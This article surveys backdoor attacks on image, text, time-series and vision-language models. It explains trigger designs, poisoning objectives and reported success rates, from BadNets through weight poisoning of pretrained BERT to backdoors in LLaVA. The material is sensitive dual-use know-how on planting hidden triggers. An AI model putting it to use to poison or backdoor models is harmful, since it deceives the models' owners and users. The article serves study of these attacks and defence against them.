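# Backdoor attacks on time series compared with attacks on images and text

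## What a backdoor attack is, and how the three kinds of data differ

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves, in a way the attacker has chosen, on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a harmless-looking sentence in a review or a small bump in a sensor reading. Anyone who knows the trigger can switch on the hidden behaviour. The model's owner doesn't know it, and sees a model that passes its tests.

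The risk of a backdoor comes from shortcuts people take when they build models. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), lists the usual ones: training on datasets from the internet, renting a cloud platform for the training, or starting from a model somebody else has trained. Each shortcut saves money but lets an outsider influence what the model learns.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. Others applied it to text and later to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as traffic counts or heart signals. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a paper on attacks against forecasting models, explains that work on time series began with classification because that task is most like classifying images. It credits the first backdoor in a forecasting model to Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BackTime*.

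### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, at test time, so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor attacker puts the fault in the model on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these test-time attacks "evasion". Li and colleagues note that an evasion attacker typically has to query the model many times to find a change that makes it fail, while a backdoor attacker already has a trigger that works. They attribute adversarial examples to differences between what models and people respond to in the input, and backdoors to a neural network's spare capacity, which lets it store a link between trigger and output on top of everything it learns about the task.

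Most backdoor attacks rely on poisoning, which means tampering with training data, but much poisoning has other aims. In what NIST calls availability poisoning, the attacker degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. In an early case, a flood of spam containing words from legitimate mail taught a spam filter to block real messages. Anyone monitoring the model's accuracy will notice such an attack, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. NIST also distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on a few specific inputs, from backdoors, which work on any input that contains the trigger.

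A backdoor attacker usually needs to control the test data as well as the training data, because someone has to put the trigger into a live input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both, which slightly overstates the requirement. Li and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger already occurs in the world, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anything at test time.

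### The training objective

Suppose a classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ learns from pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. The attacker picks some of the pairs, $D_p$, and leaves the rest, $D_c$, clean. Write $G(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the target label, the class that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Backdoor training then amounts to

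$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(G(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the desired output, and $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered pairs count. The sum over $D_c$ keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The sum over $D_p$ ties the trigger to the target label.

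With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training on a dataset in which the attacker has replaced the pairs in $D_p$ with triggered, relabelled ones. An attacker who can only alter data therefore never has to run the optimisation, because the victim runs it. Li and colleagues write the same objective with averages instead of sums, and add a term for the chance that a person or a program spots the altered examples, which an attacker who cares about stealth also tries to make small.

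The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. It can be counted in images, documents or time steps, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Some attackers cannot change the labels, and others prefer not to because a picture of a dog labelled "cat" looks wrong to anyone who checks. They use a clean-label attack, in which every altered example keeps its correct label. NIST says these attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

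The formula also applies to forecasting, but the attacker needs a target pattern instead of a target label because a forecasting model outputs a sequence of future values. The target pattern is the curve the attacker wants the model to predict when its input contains the trigger. *BadTime* (2025), on attacks against long-range forecasts, splits the training set into the same clean and poisoned subsets.

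### BadNets

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values. Their network, when trained on clean data, classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so the trigger could not appear by accident.

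Gu and colleagues drew a random share of the training images, made copies with the trigger pixel added, gave the copies the label they wanted and added them to the training set. The originals stayed in with their correct labels. Each copied image therefore appeared twice, once with the pixel and once without, and only the pixel could account for the different label. After retraining the network, they tested it on new images with and without the trigger. They did this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another.

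Two measures describe the outcome of an experiment like this. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the backdoored classifier gets right. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Gu and colleagues reported error rates instead, counting a triggered image as an error when the network did not give the attacker's label. The highest error rate on triggered images was 0.09%, so ASR was at least 99.91% for every pair of digits. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the honest network and sometimes fell. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Raising that share made the backdoor more reliable but increased clean error.

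Images of digits are an easy case because they all have the same dark corner. Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector of American traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images in which signs appear at different sizes and angles. They tried to make the detector classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, with pictures about the size of a Post-it note as triggers.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average over classes (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Stop signs read as speed-limit signs (%) |
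|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0 | 88.3 | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored network's average accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of a network without the backdoor, which is fair for the yellow square and flower triggers. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points, and a user who checked each class might well have questioned the drop. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but this result comes from a single photograph.

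In their last experiment, they tested whether a backdoor survives when the victim adapts the model to a new task. They retrained the final layers of the American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network got 74.9% of clean signs right and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor got 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, since the trigger no longer forced a particular answer but still lowered accuracy.

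### What the attacker can reach

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists three ways to mount an attack: poison only the training data, poison the data and interfere with training, or modify the model directly. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same list for time series classifiers, so the division doesn't depend on the kind of data.

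Under data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training examples and the victim does everything else, including training the model. This is the attacker's weakest position and the defender's strongest, because the defender holds the data, the training run and the finished model, and can inspect all of them. The attacker can't tune a trigger to the victim's model, because that model doesn't exist yet. Attackers usually train a surrogate model to stand in for it and tune the trigger against that.

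Training control means that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, as a dishonest cloud provider might. The attacker can change the loss, the learning rate or the order of the examples, and can adjust the trigger and the model together. The defender has only the finished model and any clean data they have kept. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the model on a private validation set and rejects it if accuracy falls below an agreed figure, so the attacker has to keep accuracy on clean data high.

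BadNets does not fit cleanly into either category. Jiang and colleagues classify it as data poisoning, and its basic method changes only the data. But in some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

An attacker can also edit a network's weights directly, which needs no poisoned data. Gu and colleagues edited some weights to strengthen the Swedish backdoor. They found a few groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before passing the network on. Accuracy on triggered signs dropped from 61.6% to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built backdoors by editing weights directly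 and kept the ASR above 96% across four datasets and four network designs. They argue that this gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning does, enough to get past many defences. Li and colleagues cite an attack that put a backdoor into an image classifier by flipping only 84 of the 88 million bits that stored its weights.

### Images, text and tables of numbers

Models process an image as a large grid of numbers. Even an MNIST digit has 784 of them. The values are continuous, or nearly so, so an attacker can change each pixel slightly and use the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, to choose the direction of the change. The size of the change is also easy to measure as the pixel-by-pixel distance between the altered image and the original.

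Text is a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a word by 1%. Any change turns it into a different word, and the gradient doesn't directly give a valid replacement. Readers also expect text to follow rules that don't apply to pixels. Li and colleagues note that changing one word or even one character may be visible because it can break the spelling or grammar. NIST adds that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would ideally preserve the sentence's meaning too.

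A multivariate time series is a table of real numbers with $T$ rows and $N$ columns. Each row is a time step, and each column is a channel, which is one of the quantities recorded at every step. A channel might be the traffic count at one of many road sensors, or the temperature at a weather station that also records wind and pressure. The rows have an order, as words do, and shuffling them destroys the information. The columns tend to move together, since a traffic jam at one sensor soon reaches the next. Because the entries are real numbers, the gradient methods that work on pixels also work on time series.

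Time series have received less attention than images and text. In March 2025, NIST listed images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tabular data as the most common types of data in research on attacks. It did not list time series.

Jiang and colleagues argue that time series are harder to attack than images because a series often has a single channel and a limited length, so a fixed pattern takes up a larger part of it and stands out more. The sizes of single-channel data support this, since a series of 12 readings gives an attacker far fewer values to change than an MNIST digit with 784 pixels. With many channels, the difference can disappear. Twelve steps from 100 sensors contain 1,200 values, although the attacker can't choose them all freely because the sensors are correlated.

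### Classification, forecasting and windows

Classifying a time series means giving one label to a whole recording, such as deciding from a heart trace whether the rhythm is normal. The training set is a collection of separate, labeled recordings. The objective above, clean accuracy, and ASR all apply unchanged.

Forecasting starts from one long table instead, and the practitioner has to cut the training examples out of it. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, a paper on defences, set the procedure out. Choose a time $t$. The history is the $L_{\text{in}}$ rows just before $t$, and the future is the $L_{\text{out}}$ rows from $t$ onwards:

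$$X_{t,h} = X[t-L_{\text{in}} : t], \qquad X_{t,f} = X[t : t+L_{\text{out}}]$$

The history and the future together make one window. The model predicts the future from the history, and the loss is usually the mean absolute or mean squared difference between the predicted and true values. Moving $t$ forward by one step gives the next window, which overlaps almost entirely with the one before.

Nguyen and colleagues use windows with 12 steps of history and 12 of future. A table with 1,000 rows then yields 977 windows. Any row away from the two ends appears in 24 of them, 12 times as history and 12 times as future, so an attacker who alters one reading in that row alters 24 training examples. The poisoning rate therefore depends on whether it is measured in timestamps or windows. The attacks that Nguyen and colleagues test poison 3% of the timestamps in 30% of the channels, but the share of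 windows containing an altered value can be far higher than 3%.

In classification, the label is separate from the input, so an attacker can change it alone. In forecasting, the "label" of a window is the next stretch of the same table. An attacker who wants to teach the model a false future therefore has to write it into the data, and because windows overlap, those false values later serve as history for other windows. As Nguyen and colleagues define the goal, the attacker must also make the forecasts for the attacked channels follow the target pattern without changing the forecasts for the others.

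### Questions that the differences raise

A trigger in an image can be a fixed patch or a faint disturbance spread over every pixel. In text, it must consist of words or characters, or perhaps sentence structure. In a time series, it is a pattern of values over time. An attacker may use a static trigger, which is the same in every input, or a sample-specific trigger, which is computed for each one. Forecasting narrows the choice because the attacker must set the trigger's values before they enter a live stream, without having seen the readings that would have come next.

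Lin and colleagues hold that people are poor judges of time series because reading one often takes specialist knowledge, as with share prices, so an alteration is harder to see than it would be in a picture or a sentence. They therefore use anomaly detection programs to judge stealth. Jiang and colleagues hold that a fixed pattern is *more* noticeable on a series than on an image. The two claims are compatible if one concerns the reader and the other the amount of room in the data, but they suggest opposite answers to whether series are a good place to hide a trigger. The chance of someone noticing also depends on who inspects the data, since a cardiologist looks at a heart trace, while a traffic engineer may have hundreds of sensors, most of which nobody looks at.

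Success is the hardest of the three to compare. For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the target label, though this measure has its own faults. A forecast never matches the target pattern exactly, so evaluators have to decide how small the error, in units such as vehicles or degrees, must be for the attack to count as a success.

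## Triggers in images

BadNets put the same easily visible patch in every poisoned image and gave those images the wrong labels. Most later designs try to remove one of these weaknesses.

### Faint patterns over the whole image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, replaced the patch with a second picture laid faintly over the first. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ the pattern, the triggered image is

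$$G(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a grid of random pixels. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the random grid is hard to notice.

They assumed a weak attacker, who slips a few images into the training set and knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. They attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. After training with 115 poisoned images, which carried the random pattern at $\alpha = 0.2$, the network was about as accurate on clean faces as one trained without them (97.82% against 97.83%). ASR rose with the strength of the pattern at test time, from 1.83% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training set, where someone may inspect it, and make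 it stronger at test time.

The poisoning rate of about 0.02% of the images understates how much poisoning the attack required. The average person in the dataset has fewer than 500 frames, so for a typical target, the poisoned images would make up about a fifth of all the images labeled with that person's name.

### Clean-label triggers

Blending hides the pattern but leaves the wrong label in place. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how easily wrong labels expose an attacker. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were clearly wrong to anyone who looked at them.

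An attacker might respond by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, but this hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, ASR passed 50% for only one class out of ten. The network can learn to classify a picture of a bird from the bird itself, without relying on the trigger.

Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they replaced each image $x$, with its correct label $y$, by

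$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

which is the image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original on which a surrogate model does worst. A person still sees a bird, but the features a network would normally use are now misleading, so the trigger becomes the easier thing to learn. Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by following the loss during training. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss on them stayed high throughout, which is what one would expect if the network was relying on the trigger.

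With 75 poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The attacker changes only the training data, although the main experiments assume that they know the network's architecture and how the victim will train it. These first results used a fully visible patch and no data augmentation, the random flips and crops that practitioners usually apply during training. With augmentation, a patch in one corner was almost useless, so Turner and colleagues had to repeat it in all four corners. A fainter patch failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300.

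Clean-label attacks need more poison, and they generally reach a lower ASR, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *Narcissus* (2022) narrowed the gap with an attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set and requires only some example images from the target class. Clean-label attacks appeal to attackers because many defences search for examples whose labels don't fit. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, rates clean-label poison as far harder to detect for this reason.

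### Sample-specific triggers

A static trigger gives the defender something to look for, because one pattern that turns every image into the same class is a pattern that a program can try to reconstruct. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, used a second network $g$, a generator, to compute a new trigger for each image:

$$G(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m, \qquad (m, p) = g(x)$$

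Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $p$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ determines where the pattern replaces the image.

Without further constraints, the trigger generator $g$ produces the same pattern for every image. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a penalty, $\|x-x'\| / \|g(x)-g(x')\|$, which grows when two different images get similar triggers. For a tenth of the training examples, they also applied a trigger made for a different image and kept the correct label, so that the classifier would learn to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 88.16% of images with mismatched triggers, compared with 94.65% of clean images. The generator and classifier are trained together, so the attacker must control training.

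*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that requires only data poisoning. It uses steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target label, and produces a nearly identical image that hides the string as faint noise. A decoder network trains alongside it to recover the string. The noise depends on the image, so each image gets a different trigger. The attacker runs the encoder on some of the training images and relabels them with the target label. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) had already used text hidden in images as a trigger, but did not tailor it to each image. Longer text was easier for the network to learn but also easier for people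 to see.

Li and colleagues also tested how much each trigger depends on its own image by adding the noise computed for one image to another. ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on photographs of objects, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces, perhaps because aligned faces look so alike. So a trigger that varies from image to image can still behave much like a static one. The noise is also not very faint. It changed pixels by up to about 83 levels out of 255, compared with 23 for a blended trigger in the same experiment, although the researchers judged that their images looked natural.

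### Warping

The same pair who built the input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, then did away with added patterns. Their trigger bends the image slightly. Each position $u$ in the new image takes its colour from a nearby position in the old one:

$$G(x)(u) = x\big(u + M(u)\big)$$

The warping field $M$ is a map of small shifts. The attacker chooses random shifts at a 4 by 4 grid of points, scales them down and interpolates smoothly between them. $M$ stays fixed for the whole attack, so the warp is a static trigger, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image.

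The attacker again controls training. In early versions, the network learned to detect small pixel-level traces of the warping, which made the backdoor easier for a defence to find. Nguyen and Tran therefore distorted the warp at random in a fifth of the training examples and kept their correct labels, so that only the exact warp would set off the backdoor. People asked to pick out the altered images missed 38.6% of the warped ones and 8.7% of those with a patch.

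The table gives one result for each design so far. The poisoning rate is the share of training images.

| Trigger | Attacker's access | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended random pattern (Chen and colleagues) | Data poisoning | YouTube faces | about 0.02% | 97.82 | 97.43 |
| Clean-label patch (Turner and colleagues) | Data poisoning, architecture known | CIFAR-10 | 0.15% | 87 | over 50 for half the classes |
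| Input-aware pattern (Nguyen and Tran) | Training control | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.65 | 99.32 |
| Steganographic noise (Li and colleagues) | Data poisoning | ImageNet, 200 classes | 10% | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| Warp (Nguyen and Tran) | Training control | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.15 | 99.55 |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the datasets, networks and poisoning rates differ. For instance, the network reached the 87% given for the clean-label attack without augmentation, and the poison had no visible effect on that figure. A rate of 10% wasn't always necessary either, since Li and colleagues still got an ASR above 95% when they poisoned 2% of the images. Researchers now try much lower rates. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses 0.01% by default, which is five images on CIFAR-10.

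### Changes in the frequency domain

An image can be written as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast waves for fine detail. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, computes the strength of each wave. An attacker can change a few of these strengths and convert the result back into pixels:

$$G(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x) + \Delta\big)$$

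where $\mathcal{D}$ is the transform and $\Delta$ is zero except at the chosen frequencies. Each wave runs across the whole picture, so the change spreads thinly over the pixels.

This line of work began by examining existing triggers. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) compared the frequencies in clean images with those in triggered ones. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so a trigger that adds high frequencies can stand out in the spectrum even when the picture looks normal. Attackers then began to choose the frequencies deliberately. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes two earlier methods, one that blends in the low frequencies of a second image and one that alters one middle and one high frequency. Its own attack picks the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive.

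Some frequency-domain attacks need only data poisoning, including the one in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022). In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024), the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so they test candidate triggers on a surrogate. The search also penalises large changes to the frequencies, because someone who runs a frequency transform on the image can still detect a trigger that the eye can't see. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) criticises two earlier frequency attacks, FIBA and FTrojan, for leaving triggers that can be detected this way.

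### Physical objects

All of these designs require the attacker to edit the image file. Someone standing in front of a camera can't do that, but can wear a trigger. Chen and colleagues used glasses as the trigger and applied their blending formula only to the pixels the glasses cover. In the training images they set $\alpha = 0.2$, so the glasses were barely visible. At test time they set $\alpha = 1$, which corresponds to a person actually wearing the glasses.

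Fifty-seven poisoned images with digitally added, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%. The same number of images with large black-framed reading glasses gave an ASR of 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. Koffas (2021) ran experiments on images, text and sound for the master's thesis *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* and likewise found that larger triggers gave a higher ASR in almost all cases.

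Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends in real glasses, from five angles each. To plant this backdoor, they had to poison the training data with real photographs as well as digitally edited ones. They always tested on a person whose face was not among the poisoned images. With sunglasses, the attack reached an ASR of 100% for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. With reading glasses, it reached at least 20% for every person after 80 poisoned images, or one successful photograph out of five. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, with seven objects and 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. They concluded that physical triggers can work very well if the attacker plans carefully around the object's limits.

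### Why images are forgiving

Part of the reason so many designs work is that an image contains a lot of numbers. Suppose a trigger adds or subtracts a small amount $\delta$ at each of $n$ pixel values, following a fixed list of random signs $t_i = \pm 1$. A detector can multiply each value by its sign and add up the results:

$$\sum_i t_i\,(x_i + \delta t_i) \;=\; \sum_i t_i x_i \;+\; n\delta$$

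The trigger contributes $n\delta$. The image contributes a sum with random signs, which mostly cancels and is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the usual distance of a pixel value from mid-grey. The ratio of the trigger's contribution to the image's is therefore about $\delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. With $\delta = 5$ and $\sigma = 60$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, this ratio is about 4.6 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 32 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a series of 12 readings with an equally faint trigger, it would be 0.3, and the variation in the data would hide the trigger. A neural network need not compute this sum, but the calculation shows how a change too small to see can still be easy to learn.

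Neighbouring pixels also tend to be nearly the same, so low frequencies hold most of an image's energy. An attacker can cover a corner or shift the pixels slightly without destroying much of what the classifier needs. Since a slightly altered image is still a valid image, attackers can use gradient methods to design the trigger, as Turner and colleagues did with their perturbations and Li and colleagues did with their encoder.

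The usual architecture, a convolutional network, also helps triggers work in different positions. It slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so a filter that responds to a patch in one corner will respond to it elsewhere. The later layers determine whether that response affects the output. Koffas found that the trigger's position mattered in some networks and not in others. In networks with global average pooling, which averages each filter's response over the whole image, triggers worked in positions that the attacker had not used in training. This tolerance has limits, since the one-corner patch failed under random flips and crops.

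### Vision-language models

Recent attacks often target vision-language models, which take an image and a written question or instruction and reply in text. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection layer converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. *Phantasia* (2026) defines a backdoor in such a model as one that makes the reply to a triggered image contain text chosen by the attacker, which takes the place of the target label. An attacker who controls training can keep the rest of the reply sensible. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents two such attacks, TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise faithful description, and VLOOD, which is for attackers who don't have the original training data.

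The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the main tests, the attacker only poisons data, and about 1% of the fine-tuning examples carry the trigger. Fine-tuning trains every part of the model except the vision encoder. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for making the model refuse to answer and for making it add the attacker's text to a normal answer.

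| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA (%) | Refusal, Qwen (%) | Added text, LLaVA (%) | Added text, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faint stripes | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blended image | 97.3 | 64.3 | 93.5 | 29.9 |
| Text | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Patch and text together | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Patch alone, after training on both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

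The patch trigger does almost nothing in this benchmark, and the blended trigger outperforms it. The order was the opposite in the ImageNet classifier experiment by Li and colleagues, where, with 10% poisoning, the patch reached 99.7% attack success and the blended trigger 95.8%. The benchmark's lower poisoning rate explains much of the difference. At a 5% rate, the patch reached 99.3% attack success for refusals on LLaVA.

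They suggest that the blended trigger does better because it changes a large area and the model can react after detecting only part of it. Their evidence for partial detection comes from attention maps for two example images. Area can't be the whole explanation, because the stripes, a sine wave added across the picture, also cover all of it and still fail. They attribute this failure to the models' robustness to frequency-domain triggers. But the patch fails at the same poisoning rate and then works at 5%, so the stripes might also need more poisoned data. *FreqDoor* (2026) proposes a frequency-domain trigger for LLaVA and two other vision-language models.

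The attacks appear to do little harm to ordinary performance. LLaVA's score on questions about clean images fell from 76.7 to about 75.2, but it fell by the same amount under attacks that failed. The first score was measured before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of the drop.

The last row of the table shows that these models respond much more strongly to text than to images. After a model is trained on a patch and a text trigger together, the text alone sets off the backdoor almost every time and the patch alone never does. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. On a cube-sorting task, an image trigger and a text trigger together had an ASR of 75% to 81%, but the image trigger alone never exceeded 4%. Raising the limit on pixel changes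 from 8 to 64 levels out of 255 made no real difference. The low ASR for the image alone isn't necessarily a failure, because an attacker may want a backdoor that needs both triggers.

A trigger's strength does matter when the image alone has to control the model's output. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in LLaVA whose trigger determines what the model will say, so the attacker can choose the output after training. It worked even with triggers that had not appeared in the training data. Triggers limited to changes of 8 levels per pixel activated the backdoor less consistently than those limited to 16.

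## Triggers in text and language models

An attacker can't make a text trigger faint, as they can with a trigger blended into an image. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so every edit visibly swaps, adds or removes whole tokens.

Inside the model, each token $w$ becomes an embedding, a vector $e_w$ of several hundred numbers. These numbers are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. An attacker can use it to estimate how the loss would change if a token $w'$ took the place of $w$:

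$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; (e_{w'} - e_w)\cdot \nabla_{e_w}\ell$$

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, though, and swapping a token is a large change. An attacker who follows the gradient ends up at a vector that doesn't correspond to any token, and substituting the nearest real token may turn the sentence into nonsense.

An attacker also has less room to hide a trigger in text than in an image. Sentences in SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, average 19 words, far fewer than the number of pixel values in even a small image. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in text, and attributes it largely to the density of information in language. Most words in a sentence matter, so an attacker can't alter many of them without changing what the sentence means.

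But text gives attackers one large advantage. An image trigger has to stand out against the natural variation of the pixels, whereas a word that nobody uses has nothing to stand out against. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger into $m$ training examples, all with the target label, and a fraction $f$ of the $n$ clean examples contain the same trigger by chance, with other labels. Among all the examples with the trigger, the share that have the target label is

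$$\frac{m}{m + fn}$$

When $f$ is close to zero, this share is close to 1 regardless of the dataset's size. When the trigger is common, the attacker needs more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. This calculation is crude because it ignores how networks learn, but it implies that rare triggers should work best, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

### Inserted sentences

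Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a whole sentence as the trigger. In an invented example, a restaurant review might read "The soup went cold while we waited for spoons. My cousin collects old maps," where the second sentence is the trigger. Both sentences are normal English, but they are odd together.

Dai and Chen attacked an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and retains information about earlier words. The network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could alter some of the training data but knew nothing about the model. They inserted the trigger into negative reviews at random positions, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and relabeled those reviews as positive. They varied the position so that the model would react to the trigger anywhere in a review, which lets an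 attacker put it wherever it reads naturally.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for triggers of three lengths. The poisoning rate is the share of the 10,000 training reviews.

| Trigger length | ASR at 0.5% (%) | ASR at 1% (%) | ASR at 2% (%) | ASR at 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.52 | 81.96 | 96.76 | 98.60 |
| 10 words | 72.59 | 90.29 | 98.15 | 99.73 |
| 15 words | 78.44 | 95.47 | 98.32 | 99.40 |

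With the 15-word trigger and 100 poisoned reviews, accuracy on clean reviews was 84.37%, compared with 84.50% for a model trained on clean data. Longer triggers made the attack more effective at low poisoning rates, much as larger patches do in images, but the advantage had almost disappeared at a rate of 2%.

### Rare tokens in pretrained weights

Most people who use a language model to classify reviews now download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own examples. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put a backdoor in the pretrained model. Their triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf" and "bb", so a review containing one might read "The soup went cf cold while we waited for spoons." They avoided common words, which would set off the backdoor on unrelated text and make fine-tuning likely to overwrite it.

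This attacker has training control over the first stage only. Let $\theta$ be the weights the attacker publishes, $L_P$ the loss on triggered inputs and $L_{FT}$ the loss that the victim minimises during fine-tuning. One step of fine-tuning, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the attacker's loss by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the attacker's loss rises, so fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues penalized this conflict when they trained the weights. They also replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that signal the target class. Since the victim's data rarely contain the trigger, fine-tuning barely changes that embedding.

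They tested the attack on BERT, a widely used pretrained model, with SST-2 as the victim's dataset. When the attacker had access to that dataset, ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a model from untampered weights. When the attacker had to work from a different set of reviews, the results depended on which one:

| Attacker's substitute data | ASR, plain poisoning (%) | Clean accuracy, plain poisoning (%) | ASR, penalty and new embedding (%) | Clean accuracy, penalty and new embedding (%) |
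|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 14.5 | 83.1 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Yelp | 100 | 90.8 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Amazon | 100 | 91.4 | 100 | 92.4 |

Plain poisoning failed only on the IMDB reviews. On the other two datasets, the backdoor survived without the additional techniques, which raised clean accuracy by one or two points.

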